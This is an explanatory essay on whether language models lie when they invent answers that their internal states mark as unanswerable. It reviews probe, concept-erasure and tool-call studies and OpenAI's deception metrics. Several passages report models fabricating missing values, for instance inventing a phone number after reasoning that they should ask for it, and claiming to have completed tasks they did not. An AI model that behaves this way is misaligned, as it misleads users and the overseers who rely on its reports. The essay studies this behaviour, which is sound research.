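# Is a Language Model Lying When It Invents an Answer It Internally Registers as Unanswerable?

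## A missing detail, an invented answer and an internal signal

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, computing at each step the probability of every possible next piece. People use these models to answer questions and summarise documents, and increasingly to fill in forms and operate other software. When the material lacks a detail that the task calls for, a model will often supply one anyway, as confidently as the rest of its answer. Fabrication means stating a specific detail as if it were known when neither the input nor the model's knowledge supplies it. Researchers can often tell from the model's internal activity alone that the detail was missing. If the model in some sense registered the gap and answered anyway, it is unclear whether the answer is a lie, a mistake or something else.

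Suppose an employee gives an AI assistant a receipt and asks it to complete a travel expense form. The receipt shows an amount but no date. The form has a field for the date of purchase, which can be left blank. The assistant copies the amount correctly but writes "14 March" in the date field without comment, though neither the receipt nor the request mentions March.

### How often this happens, and what the assistant could have done

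The example is invented, but the behaviour is common. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine openly available language models as agents that operate imaging and biomedical software, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the test, 174 of the requests omitted a value that the software required. The models invented the missing value in up to 62.1% of these cases, and in 27.6% under the most accurate setting. All nine models fit on a single graphics card, so the rates may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. Document-reading software has the same problem. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a test from a company that sells such software, describes inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense documents, among which it counts receipts.

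Sometimes a form's design is partly responsible for an invented answer. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for programmers who want a model's answers in a fixed format, the programmer must mark every field as required, and the model will return a value for each. To permit a blank, the programmer must declare that the field may hold "null", meaning no value. Otherwise, the model will put a date in a date field. The expense form in the example does permit a blank, so its design doesn't excuse the assistant's invented answer.

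The model should have abstained, which means saying that the answer is unknown or missing, or asking for it, instead of giving one. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a close parallel. An agent filling in an online feedback form entered the ratings its user had specified, but had no text for a required comment, so it asked the user what to write.

A middle course is to guess and say so. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often filled in missing information without asking or telling the user. An entry reading "14 March (assumed, no date on receipt)" would be poor bookkeeping, but hardly anyone would call it a lie, because it does not assert that the purchase took place on 14 March. To assert something is to put it forward as true,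 so that others may rely on it. The bare entry "14 March" looks like an assertion, at least to the accountant who reads it.

### What a probe is and what it reads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. In most chat models, this list depends on that token and the text before it. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model used in much of this research, each list has 4,096 entries. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's list for the latest token. Nobody programmed an entry to mean "date missing", and a single entry rarely has an obvious meaning.

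A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, separately from the model, to read some property off the hidden states. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave models short passages with a question about each. For training they used 400 questions that the passage answered and 400 that it did not. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the model's reply and fitted a logistic regression, a standard simple classifier:

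p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers adjust w and b until p is near 1 for the unanswerable questions and near 0 for the answerable ones, leaving the language model unchanged. They then apply the probe to questions not used in the fitting. As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the same classifier on the model's initial layer, where each hidden state reflects only one token and so should carry no information about whether the passage contains the answer.

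Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method that needs no fitted weights. They averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones, which gave a direction in the space of hidden states. They computed directions for many layers and positions and kept the one that, when added to the hidden states, most raised the probability that the model would begin its reply with the word "unanswerable". To score a new question, they measured how far its hidden state lies along that direction, and they classified the question as unanswerable if the score was above a threshold. One of their unanswerable items pairs a passage about Norman architecture, which came before Early Gothic, with a question about what came after Early Gothic.

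It matters where the internal signal is read. Lavi and colleagues read it at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, read it at the last token of the prompt and did not let the model generate anything. On the expense form, the natural place to read it is just before the first character of the date. By then the assistant has processed the receipt and the empty field but has not written "14 March", so a reading of "unanswerable" cannot be a reaction to the date it invented.

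Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to whether the model registers a question as unanswerable, and much of the work goes into ruling these out. Kamiński and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels, which should reduce their accuracy to chance. They also trained a classifier on the words of the input alone, to check whether the phrasing revealed which questions were answerable. In one of their datasets, every question appears twice, once with the paragraphs needed to answer it and once with a necessary paragraph replaced by a similar but useless one. A study of receipts would need similar controls. If the experimenters simply deleted the date, the probe might learn to detect whether the page had any date, so they would do better to leave in an irrelevant one, such as the last day of a special offer.

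Suppose the probe passes such tests and outputs "unanswerable" just before the assistant writes the date. Then the model's hidden state at that point resembles, in the respect that the probe measures, its hidden states for other questions with missing answers. This pattern is the unanswerable signal. The word "unanswerable" comes from the researchers' labels, and the probe outputs it, not the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing something already there, which is one reason to prefer simple probes. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present but encoded nonlinearly. Slobodkin and colleagues also point out that a representation can contain information that does not affect what the model does.

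### Registering a gap, registering a falsehood and knowing the answer

Researchers have built probes for several properties besides missing information, so reports that a model "knew" its answer was bad can mean different things. Three clerks filling in the same expense form illustrate the difference. Ruth has a receipt dated 9 March but writes "14 March", so she knows the true answer. Omar has an undated receipt and a leave record showing that the employee was at home on 14 March. He doesn't know the date of the purchase, but if he writes "14 March", he knows it is false. Lena has only the undated receipt. She knows the date is missing, but if she writes "14 March", she might be right by luck.

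Registering a falsehood, as Omar does, requires a particular answer to judge, so researchers give probes for falsehood a specific answer or statement. The probe in *LUMOS* (2026) reads the hidden state after a question and one candidate answer, and it sorts correct answers from incorrect ones. Other probes work on single statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Bürger and colleagues, who trained a classifier on a model's hidden states for true and false statements and reached 94% accuracy with Llama-3-8B. The probe for unanswerable questions gets no candidate answer. It reads the hidden state produced by the question and the receipt and, if it works, detects that something is missing.

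The assistant cannot know the true answer, since neither the receipt nor anything in its training contains the date of this purchase. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model has and uses internally but does not report. Here, the assistant could at most have latent knowledge that the date is absent. If it is in any clerk's position, it is therefore in Lena's, which makes this case different from asserting a known falsehood.

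The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Some probes predict problems before there is an answer to judge. They are usually scored by AUROC. For a probe that forecasts correctness, this is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) achieved an AUROC of 0.758 at forecasting whether a model's answer would be correct, 48 tokens into the model's reasoning and before it had stated any answer. A forecast of error could reflect a missing fact, but it could equally reflect difficult arithmetic. The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) is closer to the expense form because it predicts from the model's hidden states whether a task needs an outside tool, which often means that the model lacks something it must look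 up or compute.

Kamiński and colleagues distinguish between questions that leave out a necessary quantity, questions whose accompanying text lacks the answer, and questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. The undated receipt is an example of the second kind. It is unresolved whether models represent all three in the same way.

Lena's case also shows why it helps to talk about credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. If Lena knows that the trip was in March and has no reason to favour any day, her credence in "14 March" should be 1/31, or about 0.03. Noticing that the day is missing should therefore affect how strongly she believes any particular date. Under some definitions of lying, it matters whether so low a credence counts as believing the date is false or only as not believing it is true. For the assistant, a more basic question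 is whether a pattern in its hidden states gives it credences at all. The probe's output p, also a number between 0 and 1, is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the question is unanswerable. It doesn't settle whether the model has credences, and it doesn't directly measure how strongly the model believes "14 March".

### Three possible verdicts

One verdict is that the assistant lied, because it asserted a date that it did not believe was right. Another is that it made an honest error, because it had no belief that conflicted with what it wrote, whatever the probe detected. A third is that it was indifferent to the truth and wrote a date because date fields usually contain dates, which is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit.

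Writers on this subject often choose words that assume an answer to the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that, given a mathematics problem with a missing condition, supplied a $9.99 handling charge the problem never mentioned and went on to a final answer. "Knowingly" is a strong description of this behavior, and whether it is accurate is in dispute.

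Whom to blame for the false date depends on whether it was an honest error, a lie or a result of indifference to the truth. Few people would hold a program responsible, so in practice the blame would fall on humans. If the assistant made an honest error, one would ask whether the developer sold it for a job beyond its ability, and whether the employee should have checked the form. If it lied, the developer released a system whose statements depart from what it internally registers, and even a careful employee may have had no way to notice. If it was indifferent, attention would turn to whoever rewarded it for answers that look complete, and perhaps to the designers of forms that allow no blanks.

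Whether an invented answer counts as an error, a lie or indifference also affects what to measure. Zhang and colleagues compare each field with the correct value. A correct blank earns credit, and an invented date is penalized as much as a misread one, which is reasonable if fabrication is a kind of error. Detecting lies would require measuring what the model registers as well as what it writes, and counting the cases where the two differ. Asking the model is not enough, because its answer is also an output. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, removed key details from requests and asked six models whether they had enough information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "no" or "I don't know" in 42% of cases, and the other five did so in 2% to 19%. A "yes" could come from a model that missed the gap or from one that registered it and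 did not report it. A test for indifference could supply receipts with a clear date, a smudged date and no date, and check whether the assistant's confidence changes.

In practice, the choice of verdict matters most for training. If the assistant erred because it failed to recognise the gap, it needs practice in recognising gaps. If it already recognises gaps but conceals this, that practice would be wasted, and it needs training to report what it registers. If it is indifferent to the truth, it needs training in which the reward depends on whether an answer is true, not just on whether it looks true.

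Someone who only wants correct accounts can avoid the question. Tzanis and Klontzas built agents that generate no text and can only choose among values found in the request or in the software's list of options. When a required value was missing, the agents handled the request correctly and reported the gap in 86.2% to 93.7% of cases. The method suits forms but is of little use for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

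## What experiments find inside models that answer unanswerable questions

In a 2023 study, Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether a model that invents an answer has still registered that the question has none. They used Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion), which are small and dated by current standards. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.

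The questions came from three public datasets that supply a text with each question. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions that people wrote about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph does not answer. Natural Questions contains searches that people typed into Google. To make one of these unanswerable, the researchers paired it with a paragraph from the right article that closely resembled the question but that annotators had not marked as containing the answer. MuSiQue questions require several facts from different paragraphs, and the text for the unanswerable versions lacks at least one of those facts. For the unanswerable questions in all three datasets, the model therefore gets a text that is on the right topic but lacks a detail needed to answer.

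### A hint in the prompt

Each model received the questions with two kinds of prompt. The plain prompt simply asked for an answer. The other added a hint, which told the model what to reply if the question turned out to be unanswerable. The researchers then checked only whether the model tried to answer, ignoring whether the answer was right, and summarised the results as an F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of the declined questions that really were unanswerable) with recall (the share of the unanswerable questions that the model declined):

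F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also trained a separate probe for every combination of model, dataset and prompt, and scored its predictions the same way.

| Model and dataset | Model's replies, plain prompt | Model's replies, with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Probe, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, SQuAD | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
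| Flan-T5, Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Flan-T5, MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Flan-UL2, SQuAD | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Flan-UL2, Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Flan-UL2, MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML, SQuAD | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| OPT-IML, Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| OPT-IML, MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 84.9 |

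The hint greatly changed the models' behaviour but left the probes' scores almost unchanged. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5's score rose from 5.7 to 85.6, while its probe's score rose from 86.1 to 86.2. The probe's score changed by 1.1 points or less in eight of the nine rows, all except OPT-IML on MuSiQue. So the hidden states carried information about whether a question was answerable whether or not the model's answers reflected it, and a short instruction largely determined whether they did.

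This makes the fabrications under the plain prompt harder to interpret. That prompt didn't indicate that declining was allowed, and a person may also write something down when an exam question has no "don't know" box. With the hint, all three models scored slightly higher on SQuAD than their own probes, so the probes had not found an ability that the models couldn't show. The hint also lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by 8.3% on average, which partly offset the gain.

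Newer models also respond to hints, though less strongly. Kamiński and colleagues gave four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters a one-line instruction to abstain. This raised the share of questions the models handled correctly, either by giving the right answer or by abstaining when appropriate, from 32–43% to 58–66%.

Hinting that a problem may be unanswerable can fail on hard mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on problems with missing or defective conditions. Their prompt forbade additional assumptions and told the model to reply "I don't know" if the problem lacked information. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in the main dataset. Probes that used the models' hidden states to predict whether a problem was answerable became more accurate as the working progressed, and most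 exceeded 80% accuracy by the end.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models partway through and demanded an answer. An interruption could produce a correct "I don't know" in more than half of the cases where a model had run on until it hit the length limit, and in a notable share of those where it had fabricated an answer. Many models could also explain the defect when asked why the problem was unanswerable, but that question gave away the conclusion, which weakens the evidence.

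### How strong the signal is

Slobodkin and colleagues compared their probes' F1 scores, which were between 75 and 90, with those of probes on the initial layer, which were between 15 and 48. This is a lenient comparison, because a classifier that labelled every question unanswerable would score about 67 on their SQuAD test set, 57 on MuSiQue and 82 on Natural Questions, where over two thirds of the test questions are unanswerable. The probes beat that classifier substantially on SQuAD and MuSiQue, but by only about four to six points on Natural Questions.

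Transfer between datasets is better evidence that the probes detect something general. When Slobodkin and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its score fell but stayed well above the initial-layer baseline. A probe that had learned only the quirks of SQuAD's question writers should not work on questions taken from Google searches.

Kamiński and colleagues repeated the test on six current models with up to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. Probes with shuffled labels performed at chance. So did a classifier that used only word frequencies on MuSiQue, where the same question appears in both classes. These results suggest that the signal is real for passages that lack the answer, and that it also appears in models newer than those of 2023.

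Slobodkin and colleagues also found evidence, without using a probe, that models register when a question is unanswerable. Beam search generates text by keeping several candidate replies and outputting the most probable one. The researchers checked whether any candidate acknowledged the missing answer, and counted the model as successful if one did. With three candidates, Flan-UL2's score on SQuAD rose from 50.1 to 65.4, and it rose further with more candidates. The same rule lowered performance very little on answerable questions, which means that such replies seldom appeared among the candidates there. The gain therefore wasn't just a result of longer lists containing more of every kind of reply. In many cases the model output a fabricated answer when an honest reply was close to the top of its list.

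### Erasing the signal

None of this shows that the model uses the signal. To test whether it does, Slobodkin and colleagues used a form of concept erasure that changes the hidden states just enough that no linear probe can recover a chosen property. They applied it to Flan-UL2's last layer at the first step of the model's reply, using questions from SQuAD.

Removing the signal lowered the model's F1 score for declining unanswerable questions from 50.1 to 31.2, or from 65.4 to 32.7 when the researchers also counted the other beam search candidates. The model therefore fabricated more without the signal, as one would expect if the signal had been preventing some fabrications.

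The experiment covered one model and one dataset. The erasure also disturbed something besides abstention, since the share of replies to answerable questions that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 87.1% to 82.0%. Erasing an unrelated property of similar strength would show how much of the effect is specific to answerability. The experiment erased the signal at the last layer, where a change directly affects the choice of the next word, so the result reveals little about whether earlier layers use the signal in working out a reply.

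Lavi and colleagues added a direction to hidden states, but this doesn't settle the matter either. They chose the direction for how well it prompted the reply "unanswerable", so their result shows that such a direction exists but not that the model normally relies on it. Kamiński and colleagues made neither kind of intervention and describe their results as correlational.

### Llama 3.1 and questions nobody can answer

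A 2026 study tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, for the same mismatch. It used the SelfAware dataset, which has 3,369 questions with no accompanying text. Of these, 1,031 are unanswerable because they are speculative, subjective or otherwise beyond what anyone could know. By the fifteenth of 32 layers, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. But the model correctly abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

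The test also measured each hidden state's position on the line from "answerable" to "unanswerable", where more negative numbers are further toward "unanswerable". The unanswerable questions that Llama declined averaged −1.47, and the ones it answered averaged −1.82. Llama was thus somewhat more inclined to answer the questions that its hidden states represented most clearly as unanswerable, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models fabricate answers when the signal of unanswerability is weak.

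In their 2023 study, by contrast, Slobodkin and colleagues plotted the hidden states in three dimensions. The unanswerable questions that the model answered with fabrications lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it declined. They took this as a sign that the model was uncertain and had only partly registered that these questions were unanswerable. If this pattern held generally, most fabrications would be borderline cases.

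The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different places in the model. Slobodkin and colleagues read the last layer at the start of the reply, where the hidden state largely determines the next word. A model about to write "unanswerable" will be in a distinctive state there for that reason alone, which would push the declined questions to the far end and leave the fabricated ones in the middle. The Llama measurement comes from a middle layer before the reply begins, where the next word should matter less.

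The difference in the Llama data is also small, at 0.35. Questions within each group vary by more than a full unit around the average, so the groups largely overlap. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answered question lies further out than a randomly chosen declined one about 59% of the time. It is safer to conclude that the strength of the signal had little influence on whether Llama abstained.

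The 97.4% figure has more serious problems. SelfAware's creators took its answerable questions from existing trivia collections and assembled the unanswerable ones separately. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the style or topic of a trivia question. Kamiński and colleagues separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.94 using a word-frequency classifier. A second dataset of unknowable questions had the same flaw, and a word classifier trained on either dataset worked well on the other.

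Wording explains only part of the probes' success. Kamiński and colleagues removed from their models' hidden states everything that word frequencies could predict, and probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware. But the remaining signal may not track unanswerability in general. Probes trained on the unaltered hidden states for SelfAware scored 0.46 to 0.57, close to guessing, on mathematics problems with missing information. Removing the word cues improved transfer in all six models, but the researchers leave open whether the two kinds of question share a representation. Until that is settled, a probe's success on questions about the mysteries of the universe is poor evidence that it would work on a question about the date of an undated receipt.

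The 24.4% figure should also be read with care. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, classified each of Llama's replies as an abstention or not, and only 15 of its labels were checked by hand. All 15 were correct, but that is compatible with an error rate as high as 18%. More importantly, a model can answer a SelfAware question without fabricating anything. For example, it may reasonably lay out both views when asked whether people invented or discovered mathematics, and a judge could record this as an answer.

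Llama also declined 641 of the answerable questions (27%), a slightly higher rate than for the unanswerable ones. Some of these refusals may have been appropriate, since a question counted as answerable if anybody knew the answer, even if Llama didn't. A model that declined obscure trivia questions but discussed philosophical ones would produce similar numbers without misrepresenting anything. The test included no intervention on the hidden states, so it can't show whether the signal affected Llama's choices.

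### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In the cases so far, a probe still detects the gap when the model fabricates. A model might also fabricate because something has suppressed its internal indication of a gap. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how models recognise names by splitting a hidden state into many simpler components. Some of these components respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others to names it can't. Changing them changes whether the model treats a question as one it can answer.

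Anthropic's researchers then traced how such components, which they call features, raise or lower one another's activity. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Unless suppressed, these features lead the model to reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and replies that it has no record of him.

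To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, and the model answered that he played chess.

The same failure can occur without intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they blocked the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

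In the 2023 study's fabrications, the hidden states marked the question as unanswerable and the model answered anyway. If the account is right, the mechanism that should have marked the Karpathy question as unanswerable was partly switched off, which looks more like mistaking familiarity for knowledge and would be hard to call concealment. A probe could in principle distinguish the two kinds of case by showing whether the "unanswerable" reading persists until the model commits to an answer.

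The account is based on a handful of prompts, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The researchers often had to push features well beyond their natural levels of activity to produce clear effects. Some interventions still failed, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The mechanism Anthropic traced is for facts about named people, which a model recalls from training. The same features may not be involved when the information is missing from the text in front of the model, such as the date on a receipt.

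### Reading a signal without being able to use it

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the internal information that lets a probe predict a model's errors can also be used to correct them. The model's task was medical triage, spotting patient messages that called for urgent action. The errors were missed dangers rather than invented details, but they involved the same mismatch between a model's internal information and its replies. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, separated 144 hazardous cases from 256 harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

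Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the misses by altering a model's internal activity. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through thousands of labelled medical concepts. Adjusting the relevant concepts corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had previously detected, which was no better than adjusting concepts at random.

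The other three methods were tested on Qwen. Amplifying features associated with hazards changed no replies. Shifting the hidden states towards those of correctly flagged cases did not help at moderate strength. At the highest strength tested, the best version of this shift corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 correct detections. The researchers ran out of computing time before comparing that setting with a random shift of the same size.

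The failure of these corrections is informative, but the gap between what the model "knows" and what it does is probably smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 points, which they get by subtracting the share of hazards the model caught (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). These numbers aren't directly comparable, because an AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases. The 45% also depended on a list of key phrases such as "call your doctor". With a better list, which recognised advice addressed to the care coordinator, the model's detection rate rose to 73%.

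The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that it relied largely on vocabulary. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would score about 0.83. As with SelfAware, a high probe score partly reflects how the researchers assembled the data.

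The failed corrections matter to the dispute over lying because they weaken the inference that the model's hidden states contain a ready-made verdict that it leaves out of its reply. If they did, strengthening that verdict should change the reply, but in triage it mostly did not. A few words in the prompt changed behaviour far more in the 2023 experiments than any of these internal adjustments did, though on a different task. A probe may be able to extract information that the model cannot act on, which is one reason to doubt that the signal is a belief.

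### Missing details in tool calls and conversations

The expense form is closer to a tool call than to a quiz. In a tool call, a model operates other software by writing a command with values filled in, and a required value may be missing. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning first, on pairs of such situations that differed in a single condition. When the model had everything it needed, it chose the right command 97% to 98% of the time. When a required value was missing, 95% of its responses identified the missing value in the reasoning, but only 65% asked the user for it. So in at least 30% of responses, the model identified the missing value but did not ask for it.

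In one example, a user supplied an ID and asked the model to set up two-factor authentication, which also required a phone number. The model concluded at the end of its reasoning that it should ask for the number, but then issued the command with a made-up one, "+1234567890". This is more explicit than any probe result, because the model acknowledged in writing that it should ask. However, the evidence comes from the model's written reasoning rather than its hidden states, and such reasoning does not always reflect the computation behind a reply.

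A similar split appears with ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to analyse it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

Several groups have studied hidden states during tool use, but for properties other than a missing detail. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, and probes predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found that hidden states often indicated the need for a tool when the model's behaviour did not reflect it. A need for a tool is broader than a missing detail,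 since a model may need a calculator for a fully specified problem.

In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) read the hidden state just before the model writes a value, which is the right point for the expense form. Their probe predicted whether the value would be correct with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability the model assigned to its own words. The probe was less accurate outside the dataset, model and settings it was trained on. It also predicts errors of every kind, so a low score could mean the value was missing or that the model was about to copy it from the wrong place. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) extends error detection to models with 70 billion parameters, but reads the hidden state only after the model has written the whole command.

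Kamiński and colleagues wrote 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail at a time, and tested whether probes could detect when the model had enough information to do it. Probes trained on single questions performed at or below chance for three of the four models in the middle and late layers, where they normally work best. They usually indicated that the request was complete one or two messages too early. Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages scored 0.91.

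None of these experiments trained a probe to detect that a required value was missing just before the model filled it in. The direct evidence for an internal signal that a question is unanswerable still comes from question answering, mostly in open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. It is strongest when the model is given a passage that is on topic but lacks the answer.

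## The case that the model is lying

Lena, the clerk with the undated receipt, doesn't know that "14 March" is wrong. If she wrote it on the expense form anyway, her employer might still call her a liar. The case against the AI assistant is that it does the same thing:

1. By writing "14 March" in the date field, the assistant asserts that the purchase took place on that day.
2. The assistant registers that it has no grounds for this date.
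3. The accountant relies on the entry, having no way to tell the invented date from the correctly copied amount.
4. Anyone who asserts something while registering that they have no grounds for it, and so leads others to rely on it, is lying.
5. So the assistant is lying.

It is hard to deny that the entry is an assertion. A date in a box isn't a full sentence, but the philosopher Neri Marsili notes in *Lying and Insincerity* that people can lie with sentence fragments and even with a nod. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an untruthful statement on a tax return as an example of a possible lie. It is less clear whose assertion the date is. If the employee signs the form, the accountant may take the date as the employee's word, which would make the assistant something like a ghostwriter. But the assistant also hands the completed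 form to the employee, who will assume that the date came from the receipt, so the assistant misleads the employee first, and the employee may pass on the false date in good faith.

The evidence for the second line comes from the probe experiments, which do not settle whether the internal signal is a belief. Definitions of lying concern what a speaker believes, so we will assume for now that the assistant has beliefs and credences as a person does, to see whether the fourth line is true.

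### Who classes it as deception

Researchers and developers more often call this behavior deception than lying. In its system card for GPT-5, a document describing the model's safety tests, OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. By that definition, the assistant deceives if it notes in its reasoning that the date is missing and then enters a date without comment.

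OpenAI looked for such mismatches in a large sample of typical ChatGPT conversations, using an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 2.1% from GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. On a separate set of conversations, OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and that 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive.

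OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says that training can teach reasoning models to "lie about successfully completing a task" or to be overconfident about an uncertain answer. A model that claims to have run a program it never ran contradicts its own record. An invented date is closer to the overconfident answer, which OpenAI did not call a lie.

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified deception by language models according to what the model misrepresents and how, and used this taxonomy to sort 50 existing tests. One of the seven things a model can misrepresent is its own beliefs and uncertainty, including the limits of its knowledge. It can do this by claiming a certainty it lacks, by not mentioning a gap in its knowledge, or by hedging so mildly that the reader underestimates the doubt. The assistant's entry belongs in this category because it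 doesn't mention the gap. It also belongs under false claims about the world, unless the date happens to be right.

The taxonomy gives limited support to the charge of lying. Shi and colleagues define deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs. They chose this definition to avoid questions about whether machines have minds, and a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high would meet it. They class ordinary hallucination as "behavioral" deception, a side effect of training with no evidence of a goal behind it. They also class unmentioned gaps as omission, which doesn't count as lying on the traditional definition. If the assistant lied, it lied by writing "14 March", and its silence about the receipt is at most a further deception.

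### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI has tested a situation much like the undated receipt. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and put the questions to its models anyway. A model could be asked, for example, to read a value off a chart it had never received. In the August 2025 results, o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9% of the time.

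GPT-5's improvement was narrower than those figures suggest. The test closely resembled its training, in which OpenAI gave it requests with important content removed, such as a question about an unavailable image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline, GPT-5 declined 53% and o3 declined 44%.

The improvement also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) split the missing-image questions by how strictly they specified the answer's format. With strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.1 attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 88.8%. With looser instructions, the rates were 34.1% and 54%. OpenAI attributes the rise to GPT-5.2 putting format instructions ahead of abstaining. This accounts for part of the rise, but the rate also rose by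 about 20 points with the looser instructions. The August and December figures may not be comparable, since OpenAI described the measure as confident answers in August and as attempted answers in December.

Both system cards report these results as deception rates, but an attempted answer alone doesn't meet OpenAI's own definition of deception. If the model didn't notice that the image was missing, its reply doesn't misrepresent its internal reasoning. In the same table, the December card's rate for programming tasks includes cases in which GPT-5.2 was asked to change a codebase that didn't match the task and tried to write the whole thing from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign" and a good-faith attempt. To support a charge of lying, the test would also have to check whether the model's reasoning mentioned that there was no image.

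Fabrication in this test also didn't rise and fall with deception in ordinary use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the deception rate in real conversations fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, while the fabrication rate in the missing-image test rose. Problems with missing information continued in a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model sought much less context in health conversations than GPT-5.2 did, and counts this as a weakness when information may be missing.

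### How strongly a liar must disbelieve

The traditional definition of lying has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Omar, whose leave record rules out 14 March, clearly meets the second condition if he writes that date. It is less clear whether Lena would, because she thinks the date is very probably wrong but can't rule it out.

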